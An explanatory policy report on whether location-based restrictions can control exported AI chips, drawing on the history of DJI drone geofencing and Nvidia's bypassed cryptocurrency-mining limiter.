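# Can location-based restrictions reliably contain AI systems and hardware?

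## What is a location-based restriction, and what would make one reliable?

A location-based restriction limits what a device or service may do based on where it is. Printer makers sell cartridges that work only in printers from the same region. Drone makers have programmed aircraft to stay out of airspace around airports, and governments license some exports on condition that the goods stay in the country of delivery.

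Most location-based restrictions use one of two techniques. A geofence is a boundary on a map that makes a device or service behave differently, or stop, when the device crosses it. A geofence that stops the device from working altogether is a hard lock, which is much stronger than a warning the user can dismiss. Location verification means checking where a device is and reporting the result, without necessarily limiting what the device can do. A hard lock is meant to prevent violations, while verification is meant to detect them so that somebody can decide how to respond.

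In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that the power to shut chips down remotely is itself a security weakness, because whoever holds or steals it could use it against legitimate owners. A check that only reports a chip's location adds little of this risk. The proposed Chip Security Act in the US Congress would require location verification for exported AI chips but explicitly would not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill. A European drone standard, CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), similarly separates geo-awareness, which keeps the pilot informed of airspace limits, from optional geofencing.

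### AI chips and export controls

AI chips are processors built for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, describes as the hardware foundation of modern AI. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones, such as Nvidia's H100, but not of ordinary gaming cards. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these controls on 7 October 2022 and later revised them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls are meant to limit military and surveillance uses by adversaries, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds the aim of preserving an American technological lead over China.

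BIS decides which destinations need a licence, grants or refuses applications, and investigates breaches. Its main worry after a sale is diversion, the movement of an exported product to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. A chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a customer, and each sale is a chance for a smuggler to divert it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that BIS finds suspected cases through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on customers overseas. None of these sources gives the agency a continuous record of where the chips are.

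### Four links

Any location-based restriction needs four things: a measurement of position, proof of which device the measurement belongs to, a rule for what that device may do in that place, and a person or mechanism to enforce the rule.

Some farmers graze cattle without physical fences, using equipment that depends on all four links. Each animal wears a collar with a satellite receiver, and the farmer draws the edge of the pasture on a map. When a cow nears the edge, the collar plays a warning sound, and if she keeps walking, it gives her a brief electric pulse. She can get out if any one link fails, even when the other three work. The receiver may be off by fifty metres, so that it places her in the field when she is on the road. The collar may fall off and report its own position correctly while the cow is somewhere else. The farmer may give up the lower meadow and forget to redraw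 the map, so that the collar lets her graze on a neighbour's land. The battery may also be too weak to deliver the pulse.

A location check must also confirm which device it is locating. Each mobile handset transmits a unique number when it registers with a network, and the network refuses any number on its list of stolen phones. AI chips can offer stronger proof through attestation, in which a chip proves its identity cryptographically with a secret key stored inside it. That proof is reliable only while the key stays secret, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access could potentially extract it. They propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but those tests don't show how accurate it would be across hundreds of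 thousands of chips.

Human inspectors have the same difficulty. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers that had already left for China. An inspector in that room would know where the machines were but mistake the replicas for the original servers.

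A location-based restriction needs a record of where each chip should be, and the record has to survive every resale. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands several times. The rules for each destination also change, so a table of permitted countries fixed in a chip at the factory in 2025 would already be out of date. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to send certain chips to China. On 19 November, BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States.

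Location may also be the wrong thing to check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which would have the same coordinates whether it was running cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. BIS has partly accepted this point, and for some chips even a perfect measurement of location now answers only part of the legal question. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, exporters also need a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

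Location verification still relies on people to act on what it finds. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their mechanisms detect violations but do not enforce anything by themselves. Investigators have to follow up each suspicion and penalise the violations they confirm, so an alert won't stop a smuggler if no one has time to investigate it. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and they expect a gap to remain even if the agency receives the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the 2027 fiscal year.

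### Who controls the evidence of position

Several methods can establish location, and they differ in who could falsify the result. The ranges for the electronic methods in the table come from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald also works.

| Evidence | Typical precision | Who supplies it | Who could distort it |
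|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite signals | About 3 to 100 metres | The government that runs the satellites; the device works out its own position and reports it | The holder of the device, or anyone nearby who can transmit false signals |
| Internet addresses and nearby network equipment | About 50 to 500 metres in most cities with phone masts; coarser from an address alone | Network operators and address registries | Whoever routes the device's traffic |
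| Signal delay | About 10 to 1,000 kilometres | The operator of the landmark servers, trusted computers at known places | The owner of the network around the device, or an intruder on a landmark server |
| Physical inspection | The building and the rack | The inspector | The host of the visit |

Satellite positioning provides the most precise electronic evidence of location, but it is also the easiest to fake. Civilian satellite signals are unencrypted, and IAPS cites one research team that spent about $200 building a system that could fake them and another that steered a yacht off course without its instruments detecting a problem. The signals also often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. An internet address shows where a connection appears to come from, which is enough to choose the language of a web page but is weak evidence of location when someone wants to appear elsewhere.

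Using signal delay to locate a device trades precision for security. A reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the responder is nearby, even if the device's owner wants to mislead the server. But this method may only locate a chip to within several hundred kilometres, which can be enough to confirm that it is on the right continent but may not show which side of a border it is on. For example, Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and Singapore is about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur.

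CSET judged the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only delay checks and physical inspections met all four criteria, and that every other method fell short on security. Even delay checks leave open who controls the evidence, because somebody has to run the landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald give that job to chip manufacturers, while CSET would give it to a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's arrangement looks safer because a manufacturer earns money on every chip it sells, including those that later disappear, and has little commercial reason to look for them.

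### Reliable against whom?

People can study a location-based restriction and look for ways around it. A restriction that works well against one person may be useless against another, so calling it reliable means little unless we specify whom it has to stop.

A careless user crosses a boundary by accident or because they do not know it exists. Ordinary satellite positioning and a clear warning will deal with most such cases, since these users are not trying to evade the restriction. A determined individual has the device in hand, some spare time and perhaps a few hundred dollars. This person may have little to fear from being caught, and needs to succeed only once, on one device.

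A smuggling company with money, staff and front companies is what IAPS, borrowing a classification from Aarne, Fist and Withers, calls a covertly adversarial actor, one willing to spend substantial resources on defeating a mechanism but still wanting to avoid being caught. The risk of detection can deter such a company, because if exposed it could lose its suppliers and its managers could end up in court. A state can spend far more, and in the extreme case, which IAPS calls openly adversarial, it does not care who finds out. Reporting that such a government holds forbidden chips may be useful, but it will not recover them.

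IAPS matches each class of adversary to a level of protection. It considers basic security enough for domestic companies that fear their regulator. Enforcing export controls on large international firms requires exceptionally secure software or hardware, and the hardest cases require provably secure designs. IAPS expects delay checks to deter most adversaries from trying, but acknowledges that moderately and highly advanced ones could still manipulate them. Determined individuals don't fit this scheme well, because IAPS's weakest class spends little and fears discovery, and a hobbyist with a drone may spend just as little without minding being discovered.

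A location-based restriction does not have to be unbreakable. Avellar and Grunewald count a mechanism as useful if it makes evasion more expensive. That is a sensible test for a company that smuggles for profit, but a less convincing one for a state that will pay almost any price for the chips.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A location-based restriction can fail by passing a device that is somewhere it should not be (a missed violation) or by flagging a device that is where it belongs (a false alarm). Adjusting the check to reduce one kind of error usually produces more of the other.

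Making a delay check harder to cheat also makes honest chips more likely to fail it. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A cautious regulator might allow for an opponent with a faster route and assume the speed of light in empty space, about 300,000 kilometres per second. No opponent can beat that limit, but an honest chip must then answer faster to prove that it is close, and detours and queues in real networks slow its answer. After a moderate amount of experimentation with real network delays, IAPS concluded that honest nearby chips would often fail this stricter test, perhaps more than half the time, though better calibration might lower the failure rate.

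Even a much better check can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million exported chips have been diverted, and a check catches 90% of the diverted chips but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 9,000 diverted chips and 19,800 others, so about 69% of the alarms are false. If the check only reports, it gives investigators a very good list of leads, because nearly a third of the 28,800 flagged chips were diverted, compared with 1% of all the exported chips. If the same check triggers a hard lock, it shuts down 19,800 chips whose owners did nothing wrong.

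False alarms also make smuggled chips harder to detect. If a smuggler deliberately slows a chip's replies, the area where the chip could be becomes implausibly large, and AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat this as a red flag. That works only if slow replies are unusual. If half of the compliant chips also reply too slowly, the smuggled chip will be one of several hundred thousand flagged.

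## What did no-fly zones built into drones achieve?

In 2013 DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of civilian drones, began programming its drones not to fly near airports. It replaced this block with warnings in parts of Europe in January 2024, in the United States in January 2025 and in the remaining countries from November 2025. These decisions affected almost everyone who flies a small drone in the United States, where DJI aircraft account for more than 96% of operations. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports this figure from research for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

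### How the zones developed

The first zones were circles around airports. DJI restricted flight within five miles of large international airports, according to TV Technology's *Drone Maker DJI Adds D.C. No-Fly Zone*. A drone could not take off within 1.5 miles, and farther out its maximum altitude rose with distance. In January 2015 DJI announced a mandatory firmware update that added a zone centred on downtown Washington. The announcement, published in sUAS News as *DJI Announces Mandatory Firmware Update* (2015), also included plans to cover more than 10,000 airports and to stop drones from flying across national borders.

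In the summer of 2015, after close calls between drones and aircraft at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America. The bill had stalled by November (Leswing, 2015). DJI opposed any such law. That month DJI (2015) announced a new system, Geospatial Environment Online (GEO), and argued that the company had found authorised operators already working in almost every place where a geofence seemed sensible. Brendan Schulman, then DJI's head of policy, said that strict geofencing was in most instances "the wrong approach for this technology".

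GEO therefore set restrictions according to risk. In a warning zone, such as a protected wildlife area, the pilot saw a message and could carry on. An authorization zone, typically around an airport, stayed locked until the pilot unlocked it with a verified account. A restricted zone, such as central Washington, stayed locked for everyone. DJI also added prisons and power plants to the map, and began sending pilots temporary restrictions for forest fires, stadium events and official visits.

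A later version, GEO 2.0, replaced many of the circles with shapes that followed runways and the paths of approaching aircraft. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, applauded the change, but it was not neutral because it had worked with DJI on the new version.

### How the lock worked

Each drone stored a map of the zones, which DJI updated through its firmware and flight app. A satellite receiver on the drone worked out its position, and the software compared it with the map. The software's response depended on the type of zone. The table shows the layout DJI published for airports.

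| Zone | Where it lay | What the drone did | How a pilot could fly there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | A strip 1.2 km wide along the runway and 3 km beyond each end | Would not take off; slowed and hovered at the boundary | Apply to DJI with proof of permission |
| Altitude | Two areas beyond the restricted zone, reaching about 12 km farther out | Stayed below 60 metres in the inner area and 150 metres in the outer one | Apply to DJI to fly higher |
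| Authorization | An oval around the runway, with a 4 km semicircle at each end | Would not take off until the pilot unlocked the zone | Unlock with a verified account |
| Enhanced warning | A band 2 km wide around the authorization zone | Displayed a warning | Press "Confirm" |

The check relied on satellite signals. If a drone entered a restricted zone without a signal, it landed automatically when the signal returned.

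The drone enforced the rule itself, so this design needed no inspector or investigator. However, the rule protected only the places that DJI locked on its map. For example, DJI left heliports unlocked and gave pilots at most a warning near them, because it interpreted a US law on model aircraft as covering airports but not heliports. But a helicopter landing at a hospital is at least as exposed to a low-flying drone as an airliner is.

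### How rescue services unlocked a zone

Police officers, firefighters and rescue teams often have good reasons to fly where a lock prevents it. DJI offered two official ways to unlock a zone. In an authorization zone, pilots could unlock it on the spot by confirming their phone number and declaring that they had permission to fly. The zone then stayed open to them for 24 hours. DJI did not check the declaration, but it kept a record linking the flight to a real person in case the authorities investigated later.

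Pilots had to apply in advance to fly in restricted zones. They gave DJI the drone's serial number, the area and the dates, and attached proof of permission. A DJI employee reviewed the request, and the pilot then loaded a certificate onto that drone. DJI aimed to finish each review within an hour. It had come under pressure to speed up, and DroneLife (2018) reported that DJI had promised to send professional pilots their unlocking codes within 30 minutes, noting that businesses sometimes had difficulty opening airspace in time.

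*QEP* (Singh, 2021), published on DJI's own site, describes a separate scheme that the company created for government agencies. Approved agencies received certificates that lasted at least five years and removed the limits across a whole country. Approval took up to about three days in North America and up to ten working days in Europe, so an agency had to apply well before an emergency. It also had to send DJI an updated list whenever it replaced a drone, because each certificate worked only on the aircraft and accounts named in the application. The Swedish police joined the scheme and said their drones then had no altitude or geofencing limits.

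All of this resulted from using a hard lock. Some people will always have a right to be inside the boundary, so whoever runs the lock must also run an office that can recognise them quickly. The same would be true of a hard lock on chips.

### What sighting reports can and cannot tell us

DJI's geofencing was in force throughout 2014–2018, but aircraft crews still reported more drone sightings to the FAA. The FAA received 1,762 of these reports in 2016, or 147 a month, and 1,699 in the first nine months of 2017, or about 188 a month. Over the whole period, it recorded 6,117 reports of near encounters, according to *Evaluating Small UAS Near Midair Collision Risk Using AeroScope and ADS-B*.

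Geofencing may still have helped, since many more people were flying drones by 2017 and sightings might have risen faster without the lock. Pilots who glimpse a small object near the wing also usually cannot tell who made it or whether its owner had unlocked a zone. Many drones go unseen. According to *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*, a news release from Embry-Riddle, a US aeronautical university, skilled pilots approaching a runway usually cannot see a drone in their airspace, especially if it is hovering.

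Sensor data gives another reason for caution. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, placed receivers near three smaller US airports and found that the places where drones flew most did not predict where crews had reported sightings. However, there were only 21 reports around Daytona Beach, Florida, over roughly ten years, and only seven around the other two airports combined.

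### What sensors recorded while the lock was in force

Sensors can record flights that nobody sees. For *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (2019), Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues put a radio receiver on the roof of a commercial building in Tampa, Florida, for 19 days in February and March 2018. It picked up signals between DJI drones and their controllers, mostly from within six miles. The researchers removed incomplete records and plotted the remaining 258 detections of 77 drones on DJI's map of zones.

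None of the 258 detections was in a restricted zone, and only two were in authorization zones. But half, 129, were in enhanced warning zones, where the pilot had to dismiss a message before continuing. The researchers concluded that geofencing works only if it imposes some restriction on the flight.

Their result is the most direct evidence about DJI's lock, and it suggests that a lock keeps ordinary users out when a warning does not. The location of the restricted zones could also explain the result. They cover runways and the land just beyond, where few people live and a drone pilot would soon attract attention, while most of the Tampa detections were near houses, shops and industrial buildings. The researchers did not adjust for the size or population of each type of zone, and they had no comparison group of drones without geofencing. Their receiver could detect only DJI aircraft, which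 made up about 70% of the market at the time.

The researchers also treated flights in enhanced warning zones as poor decisions, which may be unfair to some pilots. A warning marks a possible hazard and does not mean the flight is illegal. Some pilots may have read the message, checked the rules and correctly decided they could fly.

Surprisingly few flights took place in authorization zones, given that a pilot could unlock one in a few minutes with a verified account and did not have to prove anything. If the lock explains the low number, even a small hurdle turned most people away, probably because few of them had a strong reason to fly there. This explanation would fit careless users, but we can learn little from it about people determined to reach a particular place or owners who alter their drone's firmware.

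The Tampa study also shows that a lock can leave much uncovered. Three downtown heliports, including one at Tampa General Hospital, had only warning zones, which were about a tenth of a mile in radius and not always centred on the helipads. The receiver logged 60 detections within two miles of those heliports. The researchers counted as many as 93 potential violations of US drone rules, although some pilots may have had waivers. Nearly all involved flying above 400 feet or outside the permitted hours, which a no-fly zone around an airport does little to prevent.

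Embry-Riddle researchers found similar problems near Daytona Beach International Airport, where they detected 73 DJI drones making 192 flights in 13 days. According to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*, 6.8% of the flights went above 400 feet, and one drone came within a quarter of a nautical mile of the airport's approach path.

A larger study covers the last full year before DJI removed the lock in the United States. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025) uses data collected by receivers in Indiana and Florida between November 2023 and November 2024. The FAA divides the airspace around airports into squares and sets a maximum height for routine approvals in each one. Near Daytona Beach, 48% of 335 flights went above the maximum for their square, and near Terre Haute, Indiana, 26% of 376 did. Some of those pilots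 may have held separate permissions that the researchers could not see. DJI's limits would not have stopped all of the others, because its outer altitude zone let drones climb to 150 metres (about 490 feet), above the general US limit of 400 feet.

ASSURE also found flights in places that DJI's system was meant to protect. During an official visit to Indianapolis on 24 July 2024, the receivers detected two DJI drones flying inside temporarily restricted airspace. The researchers suspected that one belonged to the police, but they were more concerned about the other because it was badly placed for security work. In Terre Haute, a drone took off from a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison and then a county jail. The researchers had no records of who held permission, so they could not tell whether the flights were illegal or whether someone had unlocked the zones.

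### Accidents before and after the change

Geofencing did not prevent every collision while it was in force. Embry-Riddle's *Drones Pose Increasing Risks to Aircraft, Study Confirms* describes how a small drone damaged the main rotor blade of an Army Black Hawk helicopter after the drone's pilot deliberately flew it out of sight. A fixed zone around an airport does not prevent drones and helicopters from colliding elsewhere.

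In January 2025 a DJI drone weighing less than 250 grams hit a Super Scooper aircraft that was fighting wildfires in Los Angeles, damaging its wing and putting it temporarily out of service. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) places the collision in the week before its report on the change, when the old system still applied, so DJI's decision to stop blocking flights did not cause it. DJI had advertised automatic wildfire restrictions since 2016, but for whatever reason they did not keep this drone away.

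None of these studies or accidents isolates the effect of geofencing, which would require comparing similar flights with and without the lock. DJI created a good opportunity for this comparison in Europe by removing the lock in stages, from Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June 2024, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. If the lock had prevented many incursions, incursions should have risen first in the countries that lost it first. DJI said in January 2025 that there was "no evidence of increased risk" in the EU, but it gave no figures. Serious incidents are also rare enough that a real increase could go unnoticed for a year.

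In the United States, ASSURE's report called the effect of the removal unknown but predicted more incursions, because so many people own DJI drones and some were already flying over prisons and other protected sites. A follow-up project, ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic (A83_A11L.UAS.122)*, collected data from November 2024 to December 2025, which includes the time of the removal. Its preliminary findings show that most flights are low, slow, short and close to the operator, but a significant share exceed the FAA's height limits near airports. The project's summary does not compare flights before and after the removal.

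### Should DJI have kept the lock?

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its US geofencing zones with official FAA data and turning restricted zones into enhanced warning zones (DJI, 2025). A pilot using a DJI controller can now take off in these zones after ticking a box to accept responsibility (DroneXL, 2025). DJI had introduced geofencing voluntarily, so it could remove the restriction through an app update without asking any regulator.

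DJI defended the decision later that week. Its most practical argument was that its zones delayed flights the FAA had already approved. The FAA's automated system, LAANC, can approve a flight near an airport instantly, but a pilot with that approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the same flight. DJI called these delays unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. It also admitted that its zones, which followed an international standard for airports, did not always match the FAA's, and that pilots were unsure where they could fly.

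These faults are real, but they do not show that DJI had to remove the lock. It could have kept the lock, used the FAA's map, and let an FAA approval unlock the drone automatically. The Embry-Riddle researchers at Daytona Beach had already recommended combining manufacturers' geofencing with the FAA's authorisation system. These changes would have removed much of the delay and confusion, but they would not have helped pilots who held other kinds of permission.

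DJI also argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for each flight and had not made geofencing mandatory in more than a decade, so it saw no reason to overrule a pilot who had accepted that responsibility. This describes the law fairly, but it does not help with people who break the rules by accident. A beginner who has never heard of controlled airspace is as responsible as a professional but much less likely to act on that responsibility.

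Critics of the removal worry most about these beginners. Engadget points out that the lock had also covered drones under 250 grams, which many newcomers buy. DJI's guide to unlocking listed an airport industry task force and the FAA's Drone Advisory Committee among the groups that had supported geofencing before the change. In the same guide, DJI called safety features such as geofencing a big reason the skies had remained safe. In 2025, however, DJI said geofencing had always been an educational tool, not an enforcement tool. That is true of the warnings, but the lock enforced restrictions by preventing drones from taking off.

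DJI also denied that it had acted because of political pressure in the United States, where Congress was considering restrictions on its products. It said it had planned the US change months earlier and delayed it to make sure the update worked.

The evidence favours keeping drones locked out of the small areas around runways, provided that the lock uses official maps and opens automatically for approved flights. The Tampa study suggests that such locks deter casual users, and few people have a legitimate reason to fly there without approval. The case for locking the wide outer zones is much weaker, because many flights there are lawful and wrongly blocking them does harm. This judgement rests on one small study in one city, and good data from Europe could change it.

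### Remote ID and geo-awareness

US regulators chose to identify drones instead of stopping them. Remote ID requires a drone to broadcast its identity and position by radio, which can help police find the pilot. The FAA has required registered drones to transmit this signal since 2023, according to Runway Girl Network. This form of location verification doesn't block lawful flights and needs no office to unlock them, but it doesn't keep drones out of any area, and it works only if someone receives the signal and acts on it.

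By April 2025 many drone owners had yet to adopt Remote ID. According to FAA figures reported by ASSURE, about 50% of registrations under the rules for commercial flying and 31% of recreational ones had Remote ID equipment, or roughly 40% overall. Receivers can detect the signal only within about ten miles, and no single network connects them. Air traffic controllers generally cannot see the data. Most flights last less than 35 minutes, so a drone may well have landed before anyone can respond.

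Remote ID also misses some of the people the authorities most want to find. Owners of drones under 250 grams can switch it off, and the drone that hit the firefighting aircraft in Los Angeles may not have been transmitting. The FBI said it would have to use "investigative means" to find the pilot. Remote ID has been more useful for studying traffic than for catching individual offenders. Ryan Wallace, who led both the Tampa study and ASSURE's research, says it gives the FAA important information about where drone activity and risk are concentrated.

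The European Union relies on geo-awareness, which means keeping pilots informed about restricted zones. Each country defines its own zones, and EASA's *Geo-Zones*, a guide from the EU's aviation safety agency, tells pilots to check them before every flight and warns of heavy fines for entering a zone without authorisation. When DJI began removing its European locks, it explained that manufacturers must let users download and display the official zones, while operators must keep them up to date (DJI, 2024). Governments now supply the map, which corrects one of the main weaknesses of DJI's old system, but the approach still depends on pilots reading and obeying the warnings.

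In November 2025, DJI (2025) announced that it would replace its remaining no-fly zones worldwide with warnings, starting with consumer and enterprise drones and moving on to agricultural models in December. It planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026 because pilots would no longer need it. That leaves aviation authorities and the police to enforce no-fly zones against DJI pilots, usually after the drone has taken off.

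## Do software limits hold when the owner has the device?

Some DJI drone owners removed the no-fly zones by altering their drones' software, years before DJI itself removed them. Any company that limits a device it has sold faces this problem, because the buyer can work on the device in private for as long as it lasts. Nvidia faced it in 2021, when it tried to make its gaming graphics cards worse at mining cryptocurrency. Both companies relied on software, including firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's hardware and normally comes from its maker.

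### Altered drone firmware

By 2017 news outlets had reported that owners were changing their drones' flight settings to get around DJI's no-fly zones and other safety limits. That July DJI said it had issued an update for all its drones that fixed the reported problems, and that it would keep releasing such fixes without announcing them. It refused warranty cover for damage caused by modifications and pointed pilots with permission to its official unlocking service. It also described geofencing as a source of information for customers, so its 2025 claim that the zones were educational was not entirely new.

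Altered drones do not seem to have become common among casual pilots straight away. In early 2018, the Tampa receiver recorded no DJI drone in a restricted zone, although it would have missed any drone that had stopped broadcasting its identity.

The war in Ukraine created far more demand for drones without software limits. In 2023 a group of Russian volunteers began distributing altered firmware that removed the flight limits from DJI drones for military use. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, reports that more than 400 service centres were installing it within about a year. The group claimed 100,000 altered drones in August 2024 and 250,000 by the end of May 2025. Outsiders cannot verify these figures, and at least one military analyst has questioned them. Shakirov finds them plausible because they imply only one or two drones per centre per day.

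DJI had stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine, but the two armies typically bought its drones through third parties and reprogrammed them, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. Buying through third parties got around the sales ban, and reprogramming removed the software limit, which left DJI with no further control over the drones.

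### Nvidia's mining limiter

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earned coins by running huge numbers of calculations, which gaming GPUs do well. In early 2021 one high-end card could earn about $15 a day. Smith and Cutress (2021) describe in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* how professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and leaving few for gamers.

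Nvidia responded with a limiter on a new card, the RTX 3060. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), a post on the company's blog, promised that the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its efficiency by about 50%. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for professional miners. Smith and Cutress doubted that the limiter would last, because miners had to defeat only one driver to free every RTX 3060. An Nvidia spokesman replied that the limiter was "not just a driver thing" and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*).

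The cards went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia admitted that a driver it had released for developers contained code meant for internal use, which removed the limit in some configurations. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that Nvidia could not undo the mistake because the driver carried the company's digital signature, so the cards accepted it as genuine. The driver also had no expiry date, and too many people had copies for Nvidia to recall it. The damage was limited because some other checks kept working and the driver ran only on Windows, while most industrial miners preferred Linux.

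In May 2021, Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that Nvidia was extending the limiter to three more models. The change applied only to newly made cards, which carried a label telling buyers about it. Nvidia could not effectively limit the cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using their existing drivers.

Outside programmers first found a way to reach about 70% of full mining speed on Nvidia's limited cards. In May 2022, about fourteen months after the first of these cards went on sale, a mining-software company restored full speed on at least one high-end model, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Harmer (2022) reported in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* that all three versions of the limiter had been partly or completely bypassed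 by 19 May. Nvidia's next driver restored the limit within two weeks of the full unlock. With that driver, an RTX 3060 ran at about 25 million mining calculations a second, compared with 46 million when unlocked. But Notebookcheck (2022) noted that owners could avoid the limit by keeping an older driver.

In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia removed the limiter about a month later without mentioning it in the release notes.

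The limiter still slowed many miners for over a year, and some who looked for a way around it downloaded malware disguised as an unlocking program. It may have kept some cards available for gamers, but mining was also becoming less profitable during 2022, so it is hard to isolate the limiter's effect. A year's delay may be enough for a company trying to get through a temporary shortage, but an export control has to last for as long as the chips are worth having.

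### Why possession favours the owner

An old rule of computer security holds that a computer is no longer yours once an intruder has unrestricted physical access to it. Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security* lists it as the third law and advises keeping important machines in a locked room. A company that wants to limit devices it has sold cannot follow that advice, because the owners it wants to restrict have the devices. It has to settle most of the design before the device ships. The owner can then spend years looking for a mistake, and failed attempts have few consequences if nobody is watching.

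When one person defeats a software limit, everyone else may also be able to. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper by Biddle, England and other Microsoft engineers about copy protection for music, films and software, calls a system weak if it is "break-once, break everywhere". Once somebody has defeated such a system on one device, others can repeat the method on theirs without understanding it. In a strong system, what an attacker learns from one device doesn't help with the next. Nvidia's limiter was weak in this sense, since the same driver or program worked for thousands of strangers.

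The damage from a weak software limit depends on how easily the workaround spreads. Biddle and colleagues argue that even weak protection works well when users are split into small, isolated groups. They also note that early file-sharing services were easiest to stop when they depended on a central server. The altered drone firmware similarly relied on its developers' servers. The developers sent it from there to service centres instead of publishing it, partly to keep it from civilians and Ukrainian forces. When unknown attackers broke into those servers in July 2025, the developers told the centres to stop using their installation equipment. Shakirov estimates that the stoppage could have delayed more than 500 drones a day. Enforcement agencies may therefore achieve more by targeting the people who distribute a workaround than by pursuing each device that uses it.

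Owners can also get around a limit by keeping old software that has a flaw. The maker can fix the flaw in its next release, but the fix protects only the devices that install it, and the people the limit targets have a strong reason not to. Nvidia's corrected drivers had no effect on cards that kept running the faulty one. To force an update, a maker usually has to withhold something, such as new features or repairs, from owners who refuse it.

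Finally, official ways to bypass a limit, such as DJI's unlocking service, create weaknesses because outsiders can steal or imitate them and insiders can release them by accident. Nvidia's engineers, for example, needed unrestricted code for development, and the company accidentally released that code in March 2021.

### Are data-centre chips different?

Nvidia's data-centre chips have better defences than its gaming cards did in 2021. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) examines whether firmware could make an AI chip stop working without a renewable licence. Nvidia's product documents for one version of the H100 describe a security controller that lets the GPU start only if its firmware carries Nvidia's signature. The controller also supports rollback protection, which uses a counter that can only go up to record the oldest firmware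 version the chip may run. Once the counter has moved past a faulty release, the owner cannot reinstall it. Such protection would have prevented miners from returning to old drivers.

A limit on where or by whom a chip may be used is also simpler to program than a limit on mining. Nvidia's driver had to recognise one kind of calculation among many legitimate ones, while Petrie's design only has to check whether the chip has a valid licence, which he expects will make it easier to build. Data-centre chips can use attestation to report which firmware they are running, so a regulator could check that an owner had installed an update, unless someone had extracted the chip's secret key.

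These defences still depend on the maker's discipline. Nvidia's gaming cards checked signatures too, and they accepted the faulty driver because Nvidia had signed it. Petrie warns that a single flawed firmware release could remain usable indefinitely on chips that never install a later one, since the counter moves only when the owner updates. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module that would block a chip from running unless its firmware was current. This would force owners to update, but also give whoever controls the updates power over every chip.

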